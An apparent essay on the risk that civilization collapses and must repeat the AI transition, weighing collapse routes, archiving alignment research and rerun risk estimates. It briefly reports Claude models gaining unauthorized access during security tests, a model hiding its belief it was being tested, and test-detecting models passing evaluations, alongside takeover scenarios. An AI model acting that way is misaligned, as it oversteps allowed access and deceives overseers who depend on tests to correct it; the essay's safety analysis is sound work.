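Researchers worked on artificial neural networks for decades before the results were good enough to attract billions in investment. If the collapse came after AI had been shown to work, the survivors' descendants would know in advance that such investment could pay off. They might also know which lines of research had succeeded.

One reply to MacAskill's model of Sisyphus risk compares a rebuilt society's knowledge that AI had worked before to knowing years ahead that software or internet commerce would make people rich. Investors would have a strong reason to search old records, and money might reach deep learning much sooner than it did the first time. The Soviet atomic bomb is a partial precedent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States had shown that such a weapon worked, even though war had devastated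 much of Soviet territory. Spies supplied much of the bomb's design, and a rebuilt society could similarly get much of the design for AI from old documents.

Hardware limits how much time this could save. If Mechanize is right about GPT-4, our researchers needed only two years once there was enough computing power, so knowing what to build would save little after that point. To save more time, the rebuilt society would have to make advanced chips sooner. Manheim suspects, with low confidence, that the order in which technologies depend on one another is hard to change. For instance, many technologies require good metals, which require large-scale industry. But a government that knew what chips were for could put an unusually large share of its wealth into making them. AI might then arrive while most people were still much poorer than people in rich countries are today.

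### Collapse during the transition

At the end of 2026, capable AI models and large stocks of the chips that run them exist, but the AI transition isn't over. If civilization collapsed now, a full recovery would therefore include capable AI. The survivors' descendants could avoid the rest of the transition only by stopping short of our present level or by refusing to go beyond it.

How much of the AI transition survivors would have to repeat depends on what the disaster destroys. If a war spared a few countries with data centers, power stations and trained staff, work on AI might resume within years, continuing the first attempt with many of the same people. If the war destroyed the factories that make advanced chips but left many of the chips, researchers could keep improving software while their hardware wore out. There would be a long gap and a second attempt only if the chips were also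 destroyed or nobody could power them, whether or not any stored models could still run.

One reply to MacAskill argues that his hundred-year threshold for a setback is too high, because losing even ten years could mean going through much of the time of perils again, and setbacks of that size are more likely than longer ones. About ten years ago, at the end of 2016, nobody had published the transformer, the design on which today's language models depend. A setback that really returned the world to that point would undo most of the progress toward advanced AI that now worries people.

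Another reply is that what matters is whether the disaster takes society from having aligned superintelligence to having none, not how many years it sets society back. If people had solved alignment two centuries earlier, a setback of one century would not make them repeat any of that work, but even a short setback could make them repeat most of it if it came at the wrong moment.

This seems a better definition than MacAskill's, though it makes collapse harder to measure. It also shows why a ten-year setback might be less serious than it sounds. Losing ten years of chip production is different from losing ten years of knowledge, since researchers who had already trained capable models would not have to rediscover the transformer. If humanity had survived half of a 10% risk from AI, a full return to the start would restore about five percentage points of risk, and a partial return would restore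 less. As conceded in the first reply, with small setbacks analysts have to ask exactly how the world has gone backwards.

The AI transition could also cause the collapse. If one country seemed about to build AI that would obey it and give it control of the future, its rivals would have a strong incentive to attack first, according to another reply to MacAskill. They might do so even if they expected the winner to be benevolent, since the leaders of some nuclear-armed states would rather keep their own power than accept foreign rule. It is therefore risky to assume that a collapse is equally likely at any time, because the danger of war may be greatest when AI is advancing fastest.

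### Routes to collapse after the transition

A collapse after the AI transition would lead to a second transition only if it destroyed the aligned AI as well as the society that made it, or at least left nobody able to run that AI.

MacAskill's first route to such a collapse is an engineered pandemic. AI might let many people design pathogens well before societies had adequate defenses. He expects even the worst pandemic to miss some people, such as remote islanders, Antarctic researchers or submarine crews, so he considers collapse more likely than extinction.

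Nuclear war is the second. An AI-driven arms race could greatly enlarge the world's arsenals before anyone used them, and MacAskill thinks a war that killed more than 90% of people would be much more likely than one that killed everyone.

A failed AI takeover could do similar damage. People might defeat the AI systems that tried to seize control, with help from aligned systems, but the fighting might include nuclear exchanges or wreck nearly all of the electrical grid. Civilization would then go through the AI transition again only if the hostile systems had been completely defeated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that humanity can recover from a collapse and still be permanently disempowered. People who rebuilt while ruled by surviving hostile systems would already have lost control of their future.

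The slowest route is a gradual decline with no single disaster. After several frightening close calls, a religious or ideological movement wins a complete ban on advanced AI. Meanwhile, birth rates stay low, industries close, and by 2400 a few hundred million people live in low-technology societies that can't make advanced chips. When the population eventually grows again, people face the development of AI a second time.

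### Objections to these routes

The most obvious objection is that aligned superintelligence would prevent all of this. MacAskill answers that the first decades after its invention could be much messier than the objection assumes. Several rival powers might have advanced AI without trusting one another, and none might be able to protect the whole world. AI could help detect new diseases but also make biological weapons cheaper, and with AI a military crisis could escalate faster.

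This is plausible, but as one reply complained, MacAskill asserts it more than he argues for it. He originally defined the first run as lasting until humanity reached "robust existential security", for which his example was stable, aligned superintelligence and reasonably good global governance. A reader objected that a world with both would have few ways left to collapse. MacAskill agreed that the model needed an earlier endpoint, when people had solved alignment but not yet governance. Another reader then asked why he expected alignment to come first, since either could make the other easier.

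Nearly everything therefore depends on how long the gap between them lasts. MacAskill's figure for q, a 10% chance of a civilization-ending setback, works out to about 0.35% a year if the gap is 30 years and about 2% a year if it is five. Sandberg put the chance of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia at 0.5% a year. With pandemics and failed takeovers added, 10% is quite believable over 30 years, but over five it would require a far more dangerous world than Sandberg thinks we live in now.

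Robots make a pandemic less likely to set civilization back. One commenter points out that they don't catch diseases or depend on farms, and a small number of AI systems could preserve practical expertise in almost every field. A plague that killed most people might therefore leave the mines, power stations and chip factories running. The commenter concludes that MacAskill's 10% for a setback from a pandemic is too high, because the pandemic would probably have to happen before robots could do most physical work. That seems right, but the objection mostly doesn't apply to nuclear war, which would also destroy machines, or to a failed AI takeover, in which some of the machines would be working against people.

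Settlements in space could also protect civilization, because if one could survive without the others, a disaster on Earth would no longer end civilization everywhere. The reply that raises this point is optimistic, but building such settlements could take a long time even with advanced AI. MacAskill estimates that civilization could double its energy use about 40 times before it needed to leave the solar system. That would take 40 years if energy use doubled every year, and 200 if it doubled every five. Settlements on Mars or in orbit could be independent long before then. They might well be enough for civilization to survive a plague, but they would offer less safety in a war between powers that could reach them.

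An evolutionary objection is that the decline in births should eventually stop, because groups that have many children will make up a growing share of the population. The main uncertainty is whether this would happen before complex industry failed. MacAskill's scenario also requires a worldwide ban on AI to last for centuries and then lapse once the population recovers. Of the four routes, this one seems the least likely to produce a rerun.

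Climate change would add few reruns of the AI transition. According to another reply, a world with aligned superintelligence would almost certainly solve it, so any collapses it caused would come mainly before the transition. Nuclear weapons are harder to dismiss, because rival states might keep them after the transition for as long as they distrusted each other.

MacAskill sees in this a modest argument for having one broadly trusted coalition control the leading AI, since fewer independent powers could then start a global war. He grants that a malevolent or incompetent coalition could lock the future into a terrible course. One reply is that rulers without foreign enemies might also treat their own people worse, which could bring unrest. An attempt to gain sole control could also provoke a war, which might cause the collapse that sole control was meant to prevent.

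### Whether a rebuilt society could abstain

People who had lost a civilization to nuclear war or hostile machines might decide not to build advanced AI at all. Mechanize holds that attempts to steer technology only delay it. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit replies that this view denies people any agency. He argues that humanity coordinates poorly now, but a more deliberate civilization could choose its own path through the possible technologies. This responds to the claim that abstaining is impossible, but it doesn't establish whether a rebuilt civilization would coordinate well enough to abstain.

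Bostrom sets out what a permanent halt to technological development would require. Enough people would have to want it, despite the pressure toward innovation. It would have to bind every country, prevent any underground movement from continuing development, and last for tens of thousands of years. It would also have to be enforced by means that don't themselves transform human life, as global surveillance or technology for controlling people's motives might.

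He was writing about a halt to technology in general, which is much more demanding than a ban on advanced AI. A society could keep antibiotics, tractors and simple computers while refusing to build huge data centers, and its inspectors would have fewer sites to monitor. Still, the ban would have to cover every country that could make advanced chips, and it would get harder to enforce as chips and training methods improved.

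Rodriguez doubts that any such agreement would hold. She could think of few technologies that the whole world had banned, and all of those had working substitutes. Only twenty-six countries had banned genetically modified crops. Nearly all countries accepted a ban on lasers designed to blind people, but developers then made lasers that dazzle them temporarily. She also notes that coercing the entire world would probably take advanced weapons and surveillance. A society that had given up AI would lack the best tool for that surveillance.

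Memory of the disaster might make people willing to try anyway. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) quotes Ord as saying that learning by trial and error works only while people "can still feel the sting of the last error". He thinks the sting lasts for a couple of election cycles, or sometimes for generations. MacAskill doesn't think the 1918 influenza left the world better prepared for COVID-19. A reply to him argues that experience of earlier pandemics probably did improve the response, including how quickly scientists developed vaccines. Both could be right, since research institutions can preserve lessons that voters have forgotten. But a collapse might destroy those institutions too, and the rebuilt society would face its decision about AI centuries later.

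The cause of the collapse would also affect what people remembered. A nuclear war would give them a reason to fear nuclear weapons, but perhaps none to fear AI. A failed AI takeover would be a much clearer warning about AI. According to one reply to MacAskill, discovering that an earlier civilization had reached something like advanced AI would radically change politics and might make the problem easier. But people would also learn from the same records how much wealth and military power AI could bring. Any government that suspected its rivals of cheating on an agreement to limit AI would have a strong reason to cheat first.

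Even a fairly robust ban on AI would have trouble lasting. If it had a 1% chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 37% chance of surviving a century and almost no chance of surviving a thousand years. It could still delay AI for generations, which might help if people used the time to prepare.

A society that kept its ban on AI would still face the other risks, possibly without the help aligned AI could give against them. If those risks stayed at the roughly 7% a century that Ord's estimates imply, a society that abstained for a thousand years would have slightly more than a 50% chance of succumbing to one of them, far above the 10% risk he assigns to AI. So abstaining would make the rebuilt civilization's future safer only if it also found another way to reduce those risks.

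## What knowledge of AI safety would survive

A rebuilt society that went on to develop advanced AI would be better off knowing what today's researchers have learned about alignment. At the end of 2026 they have papers, code, the weights of their models (the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves), and a lot of skill that nobody has written down. MacAskill thinks a collapse would probably destroy most of this without a special effort to save it, though several replies to him are more hopeful.

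### How complete the knowledge is

Even a perfect archive of alignment research would not contain a method for aligning a highly capable AI, because nobody has one yet. Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) from a document he had written for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. He considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

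Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both problems in earlier reports on its models. Someone who found those reports after a collapse would learn about these problems, but not a reliable way to stop them.

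Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is also incomplete. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how neural networks work, but it now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a worse way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering (Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

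Some of what researchers do know is hard to put on paper. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. The tool consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One describes the activity, the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description, and training improves the reconstruction. The tool helped reveal cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed someone was testing it but didn't say so. A paper can preserve the method, but the tool is another set of weights, made for one particular model.

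Other findings are rarely written up as formal papers. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved technique for reading a model's intermediate concepts in *Circuits Updates*. Results in this series are meant to be treated like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and some are minor points that the team will probably never write a paper about.

If the collapse came after the AI transition, people would already have solved alignment, so there would be more knowledge to save. But that knowledge might be harder to preserve than today's research. If AI systems had done most of the alignment work, parts of the solution might exist only in their weights, and few people might understand it well enough to write a textbook.

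### How long copies last without power

Nearly all alignment research is stored on digital devices designed for customers who replace them every few years. Solid-state drives hold each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away when the power is off. The industry standard requires a consumer drive at the end of its rated life to keep its data for only a year without power. Newer drives can last longer, but MacAskill expects some to start losing data after a few years. Hard drives keep their magnetic patterns for longer, but their moving parts deteriorate, and a drive left unused for decades may need a specialist to repair it in a clean room. Tape makers advertise lifetimes of up to 30 years, but reading an old cartridge requires a working, compatible drive.

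Paper and film last much longer. *Archiving data on paper* (2024), a post on John D. Cook's blog, quotes a writer whose 30-year-old printouts are perfectly readable and who is "quite sure" that his floppy disks from the same period are not. Acid-free paper and microfilm can last for centuries in decent conditions, and archivists commonly expect about 500 years from good microfilm. The Norwegian company Piql makes an archival film of silver halides on polyester. Its simulated aging tests suggest that the film could last up to 1,000 years, according to New Atlas' *GitHub buries 21 TB of open source data in an Arctic archive*, while Freethink's *Inside the arctic vault protecting human culture from an apocalypse* gives up to 500. Both figures are extrapolations, because polyester film has existed for less than a century.

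Suppose someone leaves the same collection of alignment papers on each of these media in a cool, dry room, and nobody touches them or restores the power. The table gives rough expectations based on these lifetimes.

| Copy | After 20 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | Probably unreadable | Lost | Lost |
| Hard drive | Partly readable after expert repair | Probably lost | Lost |
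| Magnetic tape | Mostly readable with a working drive | Probably lost | Lost |
| Acid-free paper | Readable | Readable | Perhaps readable |
| Microfilm | Readable with a magnifier | Readable with a magnifier | Probably readable |
| Piql film | Readable with a camera and computer | Readable with a camera and computer | Probably readable |

Most copies would not be in a cool, dry room, and fire, damp or looting could destroy them long before the material wore out. The number of copies may therefore matter more than the medium. If each printed copy had a 1% chance of lasting 500 years, and their fates were independent, 500 copies would give a 99% chance that at least one survived. That chance would be much lower if all 500 were in libraries in cities targeted in a nuclear war.

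Model weights are harder to use than papers, because running a model takes working chips, an operating system and drivers that match them, and a chain of other programs that depend on one another. Chips degrade, capacitors dry out and solder joints crack. Some high-end systems also must pass a license-server check before they will run. MacAskill concludes that a future civilization would have very little chance of simply switching an old aligned AI back on.

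This seems right about the old machines, but a society with powerful computers of its own wouldn't need them. If it had the file and a description of the model's design, it could write new software to run the model, since most of the computation is multiplication and addition. Small models also take up little space. Ayonrinde and Lindsey link to a demonstration on a 27-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone can download. Compressed to four bits per parameter, it would occupy 13.5 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. Paper would be much less practical, since the same model would need 675,000 pages if each held 20 kilobytes of scannable code.

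### The Arctic Code Vault

GitHub, which hosts software projects, has already put code on Piql film. On February 2, 2020, it took a snapshot of every active public project on its site. According to GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*, the 21 terabytes filled 186 reels, now stored 250 meters deep in the permafrost, in a disused coal mine on the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard. infoDOCKET's *GitHub Shares Plan for Arctic Code Vault to Preserve Open Source Software* (2019) describes a plan for 3,500-foot reels with 8.8 million pixels in each frame. An average reel holds about 113 gigabytes, enough for eight copies of the compressed 27-billion-parameter model.

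GitHub compressed most of the data and printed it as QR codes. According to Freethink, finders would need a computer, a camera and a light source to recover it. They would start with the guide on each reel, which GitHub (2020) provided in five languages and which can be read by eye. After scanning the frames and numbering the images correctly, they would decode a control frame before the rest of the data. Under the instructions in Piql's *Getting physical scans into a digital format*, they would try the newest version of this frame's format first, then older ones until one worked. Finders without Piql's software could write their own, because Piql always prints a description of the format on the film in readable form. PC Gamer's *GitHub has a copy of every open source project in its database* quotes a warning that decoding without computers is possible in theory but would be "very tedious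 and difficult".

GitHub added the Tech Tree, a collection of readable works on software, computers and the technologies behind them, for people who no longer have computers. GitHub's *If you don't make it beautiful, it's for sure doomed* says the vault also has the full text of Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Separately, GitHub stored 6,000 of the most popular projects with Project Silica, Microsoft's effort to store data in glass.

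MacAskill objects that a collapsed civilization probably couldn't read such media. Reading data stored in glass, for instance, takes special microscopes and decoding software. This would be a serious problem for an archive of farming or medical knowledge, which survivors would need at once. But people won't need to know how to align AI until they are close to building it, and by then they will have cameras, computers and microscopes. An archive of AI safety research mainly has to last, and people have to know where it is.

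A bigger problem is that anyone who opened the vault would learn far more about building AI than about making it safe. The snapshot is from almost three years before ChatGPT, so it misses nearly all the research on aligning large language models. GitHub also left out non-text files larger than 100 kilobytes from all but the more popular projects, which would exclude most model weights. But PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main free software for building neural networks, were popular public projects by then and should be in the vault.

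### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Researchers also know things that no archive contains, such as which training tricks work in practice, how to interpret a model's confusing behavior, and why some promising ideas failed. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define this tacit knowledge as knowledge that people have not put into words, and perhaps cannot, so documents and computer files can't pass it on. MacAskill expects many practical skills, such as small-scale farming, to survive a collapse because so many people have them. But few people do alignment research. If a collapse killed 99% of people at random, about 10 of every 1,000 alignment researchers would be left, and they would have more urgent things to do than research.

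MacKenzie and Spinardi studied what happens to such knowledge in nuclear weapons design. For their chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, they interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of American weapons laboratories. The designers simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines, but said they still relied on judgment to know which results to trust. One had tried to put this judgment into a classified textbook and given up. A new designer needed about five years to become useful, and in the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good ones.

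The history of the atomic bomb suggests that even a detailed description can save little work. The Soviet team had a diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb from the physicist Klaus Fuchs, but copying it took slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled that his scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Britain had sent more than twenty people to work on the original bomb, but its copy took five years. The explosive parts shrank unevenly in their molds, and the British team filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

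These delays had other causes too. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that producing the plutonium took a massive effort. The American designers also had a reason to stress the importance of their own judgment, because a proposed ban on nuclear tests threatened their work. The other countries' first nuclear tests all seem to have succeeded. Written knowledge and competent scientists were apparently enough to build a working bomb eventually, even if the written knowledge saved less work than the copyists had hoped.

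Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes an experiment that seems to be a counterexample. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but only on paper, so they never had to cast the explosives. They also had help from experienced bomb designers, which survivors wouldn't have. When the physicists wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and the designers worked out what would happen.

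Alignment research should be easier to repeat than bomb-making in some ways. Code can be copied exactly, unlike a machined metal part, and an experiment on a small model can take hours. But failure may be harder to recognize than when a bomb fizzles, because a model that can detect tests might pass them all without being aligned. Trial and error might therefore be a worse substitute for lost judgment than it was for Soviet and British bomb scientists.

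### Why more might survive than MacAskill expects

One reply to MacAskill is that data can outlast the device that stores it if people keep copying it, just as genes outlast the people who carry them. A few gigabytes of papers are almost free to copy. Suppose someone has to recopy a collection every ten years and each attempt has a 90% chance of success. A single chain of copies then has a 35% chance of lasting a century, but with ten independent chains, the chance that at least one lasts is 99%. Over 500 years, that chance falls to about 5% unless people replace broken chains with new copies from the surviving ones.

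Digital copying works only if somebody can still make or maintain computers. After a war that spared a few industrial countries, the papers would almost certainly survive. If electronics disappeared everywhere for two centuries, only copies on paper and film would be left. Another reply is that hard drives would last long enough, on the assumption that recovery takes less than a century. But regaining a hundred years of lost technology could take longer than a hundred years, and even Rodriguez's more optimistic estimate allowed for thousands.

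The same reply suggests that the most important insights in AI would fit into a small book, if its readers were willing to do a lot of tedious work to apply them. This is plausible for building AI. A few pages could explain the transformer, and a few more how to train one on text. A chapter on alignment could describe the main techniques just as briefly, but it would have to add that nobody knows whether they work on much more capable systems. The book would still be valuable because it could tell readers which problems to look for.

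Historians and investors would also search for old records, and they would have the best equipment for reading damaged media just as their society approached AI. That equipment could recover data from badly scanned film or a hard drive with seized bearings, but not from a solid-state drive whose charge had leaked away centuries before. If investors paid for the search, they would probably care more about how to build AI than about how researchers had tried to control it.

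In the most hopeful case, some AI would never stop running. If civilization collapsed after people had built superintelligence, they would presumably try very hard to save its weights. One commenter suggests that survivors could still run it on existing hardware for the first couple of decades and ask it for advice. It could tell them to move the weights from solid-state drives to hard drives and later to something more durable, and help them keep a few machines working with as few resources as possible. Since the AI could explain its own maintenance, survivors would need much less expertise than MacAskill implies.

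This plan needs a well-supplied group that has the weights, enough chips and a steady source of electricity. A company's most advanced model may exist in only a few data centers, and the staff there would have to secure food first. But only one group has to succeed. If it kept an aligned superintelligence running, the survivors might not have to repeat the AI transition.

Many scattered copies of small open models would at first survive a collapse in 2026, because people can already run them on their own computers without an internet connection. Such a model could explain basic chemistry or the main ideas in alignment research to someone with no library. It would also make mistakes that its users might not be able to catch, and unless people could make new chips, it would stop working when the last suitable computers failed. Its best use might be to help people write books while it still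 ran.

### What people would rediscover

A rebuilt society could also learn to align AI without inheriting any knowledge of how. The law professor Peter Salib suggests treating the chance that alignment knowledge survives separately from the chance that people rediscover it. He thinks the chance of rediscovery might be high, because some alignment techniques closely resemble the techniques that make AI capable. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, can improve the model's performance on difficult tasks and also train it to follow its developers' wishes. A society that used reinforcement learning to make AI more capable would probably notice that it could help with alignment too.

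Some safety research has to wait for capable AI, whatever the archives contain, and the people doing it might not need the archives much. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built is an example. Nobody could have built it much earlier, because it needs a language model good enough to describe what another model is doing. But it uses only ordinary language models and reinforcement learning, so a society with both would have all the parts.

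Salib's argument depends on alignment being fairly easy. If today's techniques continue to work as AI improves, losing every paper on them might set a rebuilt society back only a few years. If alignment requires a difficult idea that has little to do with building AI, people could rebuild all of our AI without finding it. Nobody knows whether today's techniques will work on superintelligence, so it is hard to say how useful an archive of them would be. If our civilization discovered such an idea before it collapsed, a written explanation of it would be more useful than anything else in the archive.

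### The gap between building AI and making it safe

MacAskill treats the loss of nearly all alignment knowledge as the worst case. Another reply to him is that it would be worse to lose all of it while keeping all knowledge of how to build AI.

Suppose a society that inherited nothing would need 50 years to build dangerous AI and 60 years to learn how to align it. For 10 years, it could build such AI but not align it. Suppose instead that it inherited good records on building AI but poor ones on safety, and that these cut the two times to 20 and 50 years. It would learn to do both sooner, but the dangerous period would grow from 10 years to 30. So a society that inherited more knowledge could be in greater danger, though how far this would raise p₂ also depends on how careful its people were.

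Knowledge of how to build AI seems more likely to survive than knowledge of how to make it safe. It is in textbooks, university courses and a huge number of software projects, while fewer people work on alignment and some of their results appear only in informal notes. The Arctic Code Vault already has this imbalance. The difference may be smaller at the frontier, because AI companies keep many of their best training methods secret but publish much of their safety research. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained versions of their tool for popular open models. Anthropic has not released Claude's weights. A collapse might therefore destroy the latest methods for building AI but leave many copies of older ones.

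The commenter who raised this problem then wondered whether keeping the knowledge of how to build AI might be better after all. If a shortage of computing power delayed dangerous AI, that knowledge could let useful alignment research start much earlier. Suppose a rebuilt society will have enough chips to train dangerous AI in year 50, whether or not it has our algorithms. If it has them, it might start training small models in year 20 and have 30 years to study them. If it doesn't rediscover them until year 45, it will have only five years for that research.

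Two things make this argument more convincing. Chip factories also rely on a lot of tacit knowledge, so hardware would probably take a long time to recover even with complete records of the algorithms. And if Mechanize is right about GPT-4, a lack of ideas did not delay our own researchers for long once they had the hardware.

But governments and investors who saw records of how valuable AI was might pay for chips sooner, and dangerous models would then arrive before year 50. Small models may also be poor substitutes for large ones. Lindsey's worry that models do more of their thinking without writing it down has grown as models have become more capable, so researchers might learn little about this problem from thirty years with small models. Inheriting the algorithms would probably help a society if it developed AI patiently, but harm it if it hurried.

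### Printing safety research

MacAskill proposes storing important alignment research and general scientific knowledge on paper, microfilm or etched metal in several places. When a reader asked whether someone should print a lot of AI safety papers, he replied that it could be very cheap and highly cost-effective. A thousand thirty-page papers would fill sixty 500-page volumes. Another commenter had already made a downloadable digital archive, but hadn't updated it for a couple of years. A third suggested keeping a record of each year's most important safety papers to make new editions easier to produce.

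People who found a printed collection of AI safety research would have to be able to read its language, know enough computer science to follow it, and realize that it mattered. For the first few centuries after a collapse it would be useless to everyone, and people might burn it for heat. Copies kept with books on medicine or farming, which survivors would have an immediate reason to protect, would probably have a better chance of reaching people who could use them, as would film stored in a place like Svalbard if surviving books elsewhere mentioned it.

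The choice of papers also matters, because a collection focused on safety would narrow the gap between the two kinds of knowledge, while one that also explained how to train large models could widen it. Many recent results concern particular models and would mean little to people whose AI worked differently. Accounts of what went wrong should stay useful for longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that people in later bomb programs learned from earlier ones how hard the task was, and people could learn the same about alignment from a printed book. A one-sentence warning that an AI may realize it is in a test and behave differently could be useful even if every tool for detecting the problem had disappeared.

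## Whether the second attempt would be more dangerous than the first

A rebuilt civilization might reach the AI transition with much of our safety research or with none of it. Either way, its risk of existential catastrophe, p₂, could be very different from ours, p₁. Part of the difference comes from what people mean when they put p₁ at, say, 10%. On one reading, a civilization that had survived AI once would face almost no risk in building it again.

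### Chance and ignorance

A commenter on MacAskill's model, whom he addresses as Simon, explains this reading with two coins. One is fair. The other has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which. Before the first toss, a gambler should give each coin a 50% chance of landing tails. If both land heads, the fair coin still has a 50% chance of tails on the next toss, but the other must have two heads and will never land tails.

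Simon thinks alignment might be either achievable by brute force for anyone with enough data or impossible for everyone, and we don't know which. If so, surviving the AI transition once would show that alignment is easy, and repeating it would add no risk of misaligned AI.

Another commenter pointed out that many cases fall between these extremes. People often assign some probability to each of several levels of risk, and surviving once should shift their estimates toward the lower levels. The new probability of each level is its old probability times the chance of surviving at that level, scaled so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

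For example, someone might have 90% credence that the risk is 1% and 10% credence that it is 91%. Their overall estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91%, or 10%. The chance that the risk is 1% and humanity survives is 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891, while the chance that the risk is 91% and humanity survives is 0.1 × 0.09, or 0.009. If humanity survives, their credence in the 1% risk should rise to 0.891 / (0.891 + 0.009), or 99%, and their estimate for the rerun should fall to about 1.9%.

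The table applies the same method to the estimates of four people who all put the first-run risk at 10%. The last column uses the earlier loss formula, assuming a 95% chance of recovery and a future as valuable as ours.

| Belief before the first run | Risk in the rerun, after surviving once | Future lost in a collapse after the transition |
|---|---|---|
| 90% credence in no risk, 10% in certain catastrophe | 0% | 5% |
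| 90% credence in a 1% risk, 10% in a 91% risk | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Half in a 2% risk, half in an 18% risk | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Certain that the risk is 10% | 10% | 14.5% |

In general, p₂ = p₁ − V / (1 − p₁), where V is the variance of the person's credences over the levels of risk. The more uncertain someone is about the true level, the more they should lower their estimate of it after surviving.

A single published estimate of AI risk doesn't show this spread. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), which comments on an article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, also separates risk from uncertainty in estimates of AI doom. The article models survival with several layers of protection. Grossi argues that if someone has no reason to prefer one set of inputs to another, the probability of doom is higher than it first appears, because of how the layers relate to each other.

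Some of the danger from AI seems to reflect ignorance of a fixed fact, such as whether today's training methods will work on superintelligence. But some of it looks more like chance, since a company might skip a test or a military crisis might begin at a bad time. Surviving the first attempt should therefore lower the estimated risk of an equally careful second one, though probably not to zero.

A collapse before the AI transition would provide no such evidence. If a war destroyed industrial society next year, nobody would have learned whether superintelligence is easy to align, and all four people in the table should still expect a 10% risk in the second attempt. A collapse partway through the transition would provide some evidence, but only about the systems people had already built.

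MacAskill accepted that the risk from misalignment should be lower in a rerun than in the first run, but replied that the same consideration counts against working on alignment today. If AI takeover is nearly certain or nearly impossible, and nobody can change that, alignment research achieves little in the first run either. He thinks people choosing what to work on should focus on the cases where their work could make a difference.

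That is a fair point about priorities, but the size of the risk doesn't depend on whether anyone can reduce it, so a risk budget should still use the lower p₂. Another commenter objected that the cases MacAskill sets aside matter for decisions. If AI turns out to be safe whatever people do, other global catastrophes become the main threats to the future. Even if AI posed no danger the second time, a collapse would still kill people and might prevent recovery or lead to a worse society.

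MacAskill also thinks the risk from engineered pandemics depends more on chance than the risk from misalignment does. Fifty years without a deadly release is some evidence of how likely one is, but it doesn't prove that the next fifty will be safe. Pandemics therefore make up a larger share of the risk in a second attempt than in the first.

### Why a rebuilt civilization might handle AI worse

The coin comparison leaves out the people who build the AI. In GiveWell's post, Beckstead argues that the quality of the people and institutions in charge matters whatever form a dangerous technology takes. Writing in 2015, he thought the present was a good time by historical standards to face choices about such technology, because many highly capable people cared about human welfare and relations between states were fairly favorable.

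Beckstead suggests that a disaster could stall science for decades if it destroyed the few regions that are strong in innovative science, because scientists there pass on much of what they know in person. War between states might also become more common again while weapons kept improving. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons program during the Cold War, and Beckstead expects a similar effort with better technology to be much more destructive. A government under that kind of threat would have a strong reason to rush its AI development.

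The loss of scientists matters most if recovery is quick. If recovery takes several centuries, anyone able to build advanced AI will have regained most of the lost technical skill. They could still be less careful than today's developers, or work for rulers who punish people for reporting problems.

MacAskill adds that survivors might inherit dangerous technology without the safety culture that developed around it. He also suggests regression to the mean as a reason for a higher p₂. If our civilization is handling AI unusually well, a different one will probably handle it less well.

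MacAskill thinks we are on track to do unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. In his example, the risk from AI is 5% now and 20% in a rerun, and the chance of a setback after the transition is 10%. Sisyphus risk is then about 2%, or 40% of the original AI risk. If the rerun were as safe as the first run, Sisyphus risk would be only about 0.5%.

The difference also matters for a collapse before the transition. If the chance of recovery is 95% and v is 1, MacAskill's numbers imply that such a collapse destroys 20% of the expected future. Multiplying that by Ord's 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war gives a budget entry of 1%, ten times Ord's own.

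But the 20% is hard to support. Nobody has seen another civilization approach advanced AI, so the average that ours supposedly beats is a guess. It is easy to imagine a worse history, in which a secret military program builds AI during a world war, but also possible to imagine a better one, with one cautious government and no commercial race. Someone who thinks we are doing unusually badly should, by the same reasoning, expect a second attempt to be safer.

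Differences between civilizations also limit what we can learn from surviving. Suppose there is an 80% chance that any civilization could align its AI, a 15% chance that only a careful one could, and a 5% chance that none could. If we are careful, our risk of failure is 5%, but a careless civilization's is 20%, because it would also fail in the 15% of cases where care is necessary.

If our civilization collapsed before the transition and a careless one replaced it, the risk in the rerun would be 20%. If ours had already survived the transition, we could rule out the 5% of cases where nobody can align AI, but the careless civilization's risk would still be 15/95, or about 16%. Alignment in this example depends entirely on fixed facts, not luck, yet surviving once makes the rerun only a little safer. Simon's argument rules out the danger that alignment is impossible for everyone, but the next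 builders could still lack whatever made us succeed.

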